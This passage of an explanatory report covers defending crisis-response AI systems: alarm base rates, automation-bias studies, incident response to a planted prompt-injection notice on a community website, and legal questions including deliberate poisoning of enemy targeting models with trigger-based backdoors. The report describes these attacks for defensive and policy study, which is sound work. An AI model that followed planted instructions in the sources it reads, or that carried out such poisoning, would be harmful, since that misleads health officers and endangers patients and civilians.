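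Monitoring software mostly looks for differences from the past, which both attacks and real events produce. A new variant can change patients' symptoms, so clinics use different words and the model's scores shift. When a front line moves, drones film unfamiliar roads, burnt fields and captured vehicles in new paint. An attacker can also wait for such a change and use it to hide an attack.

Two comparisons can help an operator find out why a system's answers have changed. The first is to run a saved, clean copy of the model on the same day's reports. If its answers differ from the live model's, somebody has changed the live model, possibly in a routine update. The second is to send a fixed set of old reports through the whole service each morning. If the two models agree but the old reports now get different answers, the fault is elsewhere in the software.

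If both checks come back normal, the incoming data has probably changed, and the operator needs evidence from outside the service. For a suspected variant, a laboratory can sequence samples from several hospitals. For a front line, an analyst can compare recent satellite images with reports from people nearby. A real variant should eventually appear in hospitals that use different software, whereas an attack on one feed should not. In the first days, either may appear in only one town, so the service should keep treating the reports as a possible outbreak while someone checks.

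### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an attacker has tampered with one input in 10,000. Detection software catches 95% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which sounds accurate. Among a million inputs, 100 are attacked and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. The chance that an alarm is real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

or less than one in 100.

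At 650 reports a day, the alert service would produce six or seven false alarms a day and one real alarm about every 16 days. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff would spend over an hour a day on them, or almost 11 hours if reports rose tenfold. An analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, and overworked people learn this quickly. An attacker could also trigger false alarms so that staff stop checking before the real attack.

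Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the software caught all 100 attacked inputs, that share would be only about 1%. Reducing false alarms raises it far more, as the table shows.

| Change | Real attacks flagged, per million inputs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Perfect detection | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
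| False alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Second automatic check on every flagged input | 86 | 200 | 30% |

The last row assumes that the second check confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. Adding this check means that nine more attacks are missed per million inputs. It would filter out fewer false alarms if both checks reacted to the same harmless oddities, such as a clinic's broken scanner. The second check should therefore use different information, for instance whether another clinic has reported the same illness.

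Operators can also focus on sources where attacks are more likely. If one report in 100 from unsigned, public websites is malicious, about half of the original software's alarms about those sites would be real. Sending 65 alarms a day to staff who can check only ten mainly teaches them to ignore alarms, so managers should first decide how many alarms staff can check properly in a day, then set the software to send only the most suspicious ones.

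AI agents could also handle the alarms. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, in which the US Army wants agents to read alerts from its network sensors and take defensive action automatically. An Army official warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries a way in. False alarms also matter more when software acts on them, so operators should limit an agent to steps that staff can easily reverse, such as holding a report for a second look.

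### Whether people catch wrong advice

Experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when a model is wrong, though many operators rely on them to do so. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for ten practice cases, then gave the wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

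| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. The radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than at work. But wrong advice was common in the experiment, and someone who sees one bad suggestion in a thousand has less reason to stay alert.

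People in danger may still trust a system they have just seen perform badly. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency and had a robot guide people out in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot guide them badly a few minutes earlier. The experiment was small, and some participants may have trusted the researchers more than the robot.

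People also miss events that an automated aid fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found that people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They overlooked events the aid hadn't flagged, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Analysts who rely on a detector could treat a day without alarms as proof that nobody is attacking.

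These results affect how much protection an operator can expect from human review. If a planted notice fools the assistant 10% of the time and analysts catch wrong ratings as often as the most experienced radiologists did, the attack would still succeed about 5.4% of the time. At the least experienced group's rate, it would succeed 8% of the time. Analysts may catch errors at a different rate than radiologists, so the operator should measure their rate during the red team test.

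To keep measuring afterwards, a supervisor can slip two invented reports with wrong ratings into each analyst's work every day and record how many the analyst corrects. Staff should know that this happens, and software must stop these reports from triggering real alerts. For serious cases, analysts should read the original report and write down their own rating before they see the assistant's. A warning alone isn't enough, since the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' experiment still misread most of the altered scans after hearing about the attack.

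### Responding to an attack

Suppose a vet phones to ask why the service never warned anyone about anthrax. An analyst opens the district's file and finds the trader's hidden text, which has been on the community website for 12 days. The operator should then work through these steps:

1. **Isolate the affected parts.** Staff stop the assistant from sending messages or changing records, cancel any passwords and keys it could use, and block the website's feed. If they suspect an intruder on a computer, they disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because turning it off erases evidence in its memory.
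2. **Switch to a fallback mode.** Fixed rules take over from the assistant. An analyst also phones the district's health officer at once, since patients may need treatment before the investigation is over.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Someone copies the web page, the assistant's inputs and outputs, the access logs and the exact version of the model, and notes who made each copy and when. If an outside company runs the model, the operator asks it to keep its own logs before they expire.
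4. **Restore a clean version.** A planted notice doesn't change the model, so here the operator removes the notice and makes the assistant summarise each source separately. After data poisoning, it would have to restore older data and retrain. The red team then repeats the attack, with variations, before the assistant goes back into service.
5. **Review decisions already made.** The review covers everything since the last date on which staff know the system was working properly, which may be well before the notice appeared.
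6. **Tell those affected.** They include health officers who relied on the ratings, clinics whose reports went unread, and other agencies that received the summaries. The law may set a deadline for some of these notices.

People tend to skip the third step because they want the service back. Reinstalling a computer immediately may destroy the only record of how an attacker got in, and the same attacker can then return. Copying the evidence first might take a few hours, a delay that is much easier to accept if the fallback mode is already working.

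The review usually takes the most work. In 12 days the service received about 7,800 reports, and rereading them at two minutes each would take 260 hours. Staff can start with reports that mention danger signs and come from districts the assistant rated low. If that leaves 150, one analyst can read them in five hours. The rest can wait, but staff still need to read them eventually because people other than the trader may also have planted text.

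For a system that recommends military targets, the fifth step has to begin immediately. Commanders should suspend every pending strike that the system recommended during the suspect period, then have people check the targets against fresh evidence. They also need to examine completed strikes, since survivors may still be under the rubble and the same false record may have put a neighbouring building on the target list.

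An operator can't start a full response to every alarm when more than 99 in 100 are false. A sensible first response is to hold the suspicious report, block its source for an hour and ask someone to look at the original. The full response should follow if a second, independent check supports the alarm, or if waiting could have irreversible consequences.

A correction sent by text that says only "ignore previous alert" is useless to a health officer who has received four alerts that week, and an attacker could send the same words. Each correction should include the number of the alert it replaces and what the officer should do now, and the officer should be able to confirm it by calling a phone number already on file.

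## What the law protects and who must answer for failures

An operator that has stopped an attack may still have to report the attack to regulators and compensate the people it harmed. The rules depend partly on whether there is a war. A ransomware gang that locks a hospital's files in peacetime breaks ordinary criminal law. An army that does the same to an enemy hospital also breaks international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit how armies may fight.

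### Hospitals, aid agencies and their data

Both sides in a war must respect and protect medical services, a duty that dates from 1864. ICRC's *Protection of Medical Personnel, Units and Transports During Armed Conflict* (2025) explains that respecting a hospital means not unduly interfering with its work, even in ways that only slow it down. An army may not delete, encrypt or tamper with patient data, so poisoning a hospital's records is unlawful even if no patient comes to harm. The duty to protect means that an army that learns of a serious cyber threat to a hospital must take feasible steps against it, even if the threat comes from independent hackers.

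The same rules probably cover the outbreak-alert service. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, defines medical units to include organisations that work to prevent disease, if a government runs or authorises them and they do only medical work.

Aid operations have similar protection. According to the ICRC's *Protection of Humanitarian Personnel and Objects During Armed Conflict* (2025), warring parties must let impartial aid through quickly and must not damage, delete or manipulate the data it relies on. They may inspect the aid, for instance to check that nobody diverts digital cash payments.

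The law is less clear about copying data than about altering it. The ICRC believes that a party that accepts an aid operation should respect the confidentiality of the operation's data. The party must not access records that the treaties explicitly protect, or that an organisation needs for tasks the treaties give it. This clearly covers records of the ICRC's private interviews with prisoners of war, but may not cover a food agency's list of families.

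Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, pointed out in April 2026 that no treaty on the laws of war mentions data. But Zhou reports that discussions so far have recognised that the rules protecting hospitals and aid extend to the data they rely on. A 2024 conference of states and Red Cross societies called on warring parties to follow these rules in their digital operations. The ICRC's more detailed interpretations of the law are influential but don't bind governments.

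A hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy, for example by launching cyberattacks from its computers, though the enemy has to give a warning first. An aid agency that gave an army its damage maps to help choose targets would also risk losing its protection.

Sharing computers with an army is dangerous even for a neutral agency. A data centre that serves an army can become a lawful target, and an attack on it may cut off civilians who depend on it. In *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), the ICRC asks states to separate military systems from civilian ones where feasible. A hospital choosing a cloud company should ask whether its data would be stored in the same building as an army's.

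### Whether data is an "object"

Much of the data that crisis systems use has no special protection. Weather measurements, phone locations and maps of buildings depend on the general rule that armies must not attack civilian objects. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack". States disagree about whether deleting or altering data can be an attack and whether data is an object.

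*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compared states' official positions. Of the 24 states that had discussed what counts as an attack, six counted only operations with physical effects, 12 included at least some that merely stop a system from working, and six took no clear position. Only 11 states had discussed whether data is an object. Seven thought it was, two (Israel and Denmark) thought it wasn't, and two were undecided.

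Israel and Denmark argue that lawyers have always understood objects to be things people can see and touch. The ICRC replies that protecting paper files but not their digital equivalents would defeat the law's purpose, at least for essential records such as medical, tax and bank data. But Israel and Denmark accept that an operation on data can be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical objects, which brings the two sides closer.

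The table applies each view to four operations, assuming that none of them causes injury or physical damage.

| What an army does | If data isn't an object | If data is an object |
|---|---|---|
| Plants false test results in a hospital's database | Unlawful, because hospitals have special protection | Unlawful for that reason, and as an attack on a civilian object |
| Deletes families from an aid register | Unlawful, because aid has special protection | Unlawful for that reason, and as an attack on a civilian object |
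| Adds false entries to commercial phone-location data | Probably not an attack, so only a general duty of care towards civilians applies | Possibly an unlawful attack, if the data counts as essential |
| Wipes a data centre shared by the army and a social security office | Not an attack, so the same general duty applies | Lawful only if aimed at the military data, with any expected civilian losses not excessive |

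For a poisoned hospital or aid database, the dispute over whether data is an object changes the legal reasoning more than the answer, but it matters much more for the other two cases. Biggio and Kastelic point out that if data is an object, malware that spreads through a shared data centre without distinguishing military from civilian files is unlawful in itself. But the same view might also require an army to delete military files rather than bomb the data centre, if both would bring a similar advantage, because deletion endangers civilians less.

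Treating essential civilian data as an object seems the better rule for crisis systems, because the harm from altered data is often slow and hard to trace. If someone deletes a village from a population register, a vaccine forecast may be too low months later, and it would be hard to prove that the attacker foresaw a death. But the 11 states that support this rule are fewer than 6% of the UN's members, so an operator shouldn't count on its protection.

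### Poisoning an enemy's AI

The law allows armies to deceive each other with camouflage, decoys and false information. Poisoning the data behind an enemy's targeting model during a war could also be a lawful deception, if its effects stay within the usual limits on harm to civilians.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should use data poisoning secretly and start before a war. Conti thinks poisoning qualifies as covert action, which US law lets the president order abroad after making a formal finding and notifying Congress. The laws of war don't bind such operations in peacetime, but Conti wants planners to follow the principles of those laws anyway, by poisoning only military models and making the failures appear only in clearly defined military situations.

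This argument shows at most that US law allows a president to approve the operation. The target country has its own laws against tampering with computers and could also complain that the United States had violated its sovereignty.

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore argues that the laws of war can deal with poisoning of AI systems once fighting has begun, but that most poisoning happens earlier. Those laws don't cover an act from before the war, even if it kills people later. Human rights law only partly fills this gap, because it applies only to a limited extent abroad and requires someone to identify the attacker.

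White suggests using the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which principles of humanity still protect people in cases the treaties don't cover. White admits that most lawyers think the clause applies only in armed conflict, and that it wouldn't supply detailed rules. The clause seems more useful as an argument for a new rule than as a rule.

Effects on civilians are a problem for both arguments. If an agent plants poisoned images in a closed military collection, and the model fails only when a mark painted on American trucks appears, civilians face little added risk. If the agent plants them in a public collection, anyone who trains on it, including an aid agency, may get the same fault. Souly and colleagues' experiments, in which 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, suggest that such poisoning could affect many developers at once. Conti's conditions therefore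 rule out most poisoning of public data.

Poisoning even a military model can endanger civilians, because a drone that no longer recognises trucks may attack something else. Suppose poisoning raises the share of civilian vehicles that an enemy drone system mistakes for military ones from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, the system would make four more mistakes daily. Conti accepts that an enemy might keep using a damaged model and blame the United States for the deaths. Some of that blame would be fair if its planners could have foreseen those deaths.

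The gap White describes is also narrower for poisoning that relies on a trigger. An army that planted a backdoor in peacetime still has to paint the trigger on its trucks during the war, and the laws of war cover that later act. Poisoning that works without a trigger needs no later act, so it fits White's description best.

### The digital emblem

A red cross on a hospital's roof shows pilots that they must not bomb the building, but the hospital's servers have no equivalent marking. The ICRC has been developing one since 2020. It chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem after nearly four years of consultations, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. It presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026.

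The emblem is a digital signature rather than a picture. An authority would vouch for a hospital, which would then publish a signed statement that the law protects its system. The planned standard uses DNS, the internet's address directory, so a military hacker could look up a server's address, find the statement and check that the signature is genuine. Malware could do the same automatically before spreading to another computer. The emblem wouldn't block anyone, and it wouldn't create new legal protection, as the ICRC acknowledges.

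Support for the digital emblem is broad but not very deep. In 2024, states adopted a resolution by consensus that encouraged further work on the emblem but did not commit them to using it. More than 160 technology companies back the project through an industry group, according to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*. In the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*, companies also promise not to help governments or other groups carry out cyberattacks on civilians.

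Technical work on digital emblems is slow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, planned to finish reviewing the requirements in November 2025, before designing the system and then the protocol. The requirements were still being drafted in July 2026 (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Digital Emblems*, 2026). A related report from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is due in January 2028 (ITU, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*).

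The emblem also needs a change in the law. States can amend an annex to Additional Protocol I, as they might to add a new light signal for medical aircraft. They could also negotiate a new protocol, but that would take longer. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that nobody has yet settled who would certify users. Ermert describes in *DIEM* how engineers had earlier delayed the standards work because they disagreed about how many kinds of organisation should qualify.

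Critics object that the emblem would give attackers a list of "soft targets", according to *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection*. An army could also use it to disguise a military server. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC answers the first objection in Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026). He says some people might have feared in 1864 that marking ambulances would attract fire, but the marking made them safer. The comparison has limits, because soldiers who shot at an ambulance risked retaliation against their own side, while hackers can often hide who they are.

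The objection is weak for a hospital's public website, which already identifies the hospital, but much stronger for an aid agency's register stored on a rented server under a neutral name. The designers propose letting organisations remove the emblem in dangerous situations and publishing the certificates so that people can spot misuse. Removing the emblem won't help if an attacker has already copied the server's address, so an agency should leave its most sensitive servers unmarked from the start.

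The emblem would probably not stop extortionists or states that oppose an aid group's work. It could help most with military hackers who want to obey the law and with malware that might otherwise spread to a hospital by accident.

### Reporting duties in peacetime

Hospitals are legally required to secure their systems and report incidents even in peacetime. The main deadlines start when an organisation discovers the problem.

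| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including health care | A first warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one a month later |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | The regulator within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely, and affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
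| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Health care providers and insurers, among others | Affected people within 60 days, and the government by the same deadline if 500 or more people are affected |

NIS2 also requires organisations to assess risks, plan for outages and check their suppliers' security, and it makes managers responsible for approving these measures. HIPAA requires a risk assessment, access controls and backups. Another US law requires companies that sell internet-connected medical devices, including many AI models that read scans, to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

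Another US law requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the government's detailed rule takes effect. Hospitals should check whether it applies to them yet.

These laws cover stolen data better than manipulated AI. The cattle trader's hidden instruction manipulated the assistant without affecting any patient's record, so neither GDPR nor HIPAA would require a report. NIS2 might, because it covers damage to the integrity of a service, but only if the operator falls under the directive and the incident is serious enough. A US health department that runs only an alert service may fall outside HIPAA. An operator should report such attacks to other agencies voluntarily, since the same hidden text might work on their assistants too.

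Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour, including data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A 2026 amendment postponed this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include emergency patient triage and some decisions about public benefits and asylum. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

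In the meantime, EU medical device law requires basic computer security. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and protect them from theft. An outbreak-alert service that only ranks reports doesn't seem to be on the Act's high-risk list, but its operator could still use Article 15 as a checklist when buying a model.

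### Military exemptions and immunity

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends its damage-assessment model to an aid agency, the Act can apply to that civilian use, but the model may not have gone through any of the required checks. NIS2 also excludes public bodies that work mainly on defence or national security. Armed forces have their own rules for testing and security, which outsiders often can't read or enforce.

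UN agencies and the ICRC have legal immunity so that a government cannot use its courts to seize refugee records or punish an agency for helping people it opposes. But the same immunity limits what victims can do after a breach. In May 2026, hackers exposed World Food Programme data about 600,000 households in Gaza, which Swissinfo reports was the largest known breach in the aid sector. Those families can complain to the agency but would have great difficulty suing it.

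The ICRC has its own data protection rules, an office to oversee them and an independent commission. The UN is supposed to offer people with private claims a way to settle them outside court, but it can refuse. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN rejected victims' claims for compensation, and US courts dismissed their lawsuit because of its immunity. An agency that registers people in danger should therefore set up an outside complaints panel and a compensation fund before anything goes wrong.

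### Who answers for a manipulated recommendation

If three anthrax patients die because the trader's hidden text fooled the alert service, the trader is most obviously to blame. But prosecutors might struggle to choose a charge, since posting text on a public website isn't breaking into a computer. They would first have to find the trader, who probably couldn't pay much compensation.

The **developer** may be easier to sue. A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective software sold after 9 December 2026, even if they weren't careless. Poor security can be a defect, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. But prompt injection has no complete fix, so a court would have to decide how much resistance to it people can reasonably expect. Free software published outside any business is exempt. An agency that substantially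 changes a model and supplies it to clinics could count as the manufacturer.

The **operator** is usually responsible for carelessness. A court could ask whether the agency knew about prompt injection, and whether it used the assistant's rating to choose which reports a person saw. An operator that had tested the service, set a rule for danger signs and kept its logs would have a much better defence than one that had relied on the supplier's marketing. The analysts should carry little blame if their managers gave them more reports than anyone could read.

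A commander who orders a military strike must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, even if an AI system's recommendation has been manipulated. Biggio and Kastelic note that this duty binds all states as customary law. A commander who had time to check a recent image but failed to do so can't blame the software. What counts as feasible depends on the situation, so the same omission may be excusable when troops are under fire.

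A breach of this duty isn't automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires prosecutors to show that someone intentionally attacked civilians. A commander who believed a school was a barracks lacked that intent. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes by their troops that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but if the troops were deceived too, there may be no underlying crime. Ignored warnings would weaken a claim of honest mistake, so investigators of the Minab strike should establish who received the reported warnings about old data.

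The army that planted the false data may also be responsible. If it made a school look like a barracks, expecting the enemy to bomb it, then it caused the children's deaths as much as if it had fired the missile, though this would be hard to prove. The commander who ordered the strike would still have had to verify the target.

Suppliers of military AI are hard to sue in the United States. Courts there protect contractors that built equipment to the government's approved specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. US law also bars claims against the government for harm from wartime combat. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that breaks its rules must pay compensation, but victims' families usually depend on governments to pursue it.

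On 7 December 2026, a conference in Jordan adopted a declaration on behalf of 133 states that military AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026). The principle is more useful if a specific person has the authority to reject a recommendation and the time to check it. A contract for any crisis system should also name who checks each data source, how often, and who must stop using it when a check fails. Otherwise, staff may assume that the software checks its own records, as some reportedly did before the Minab strike.
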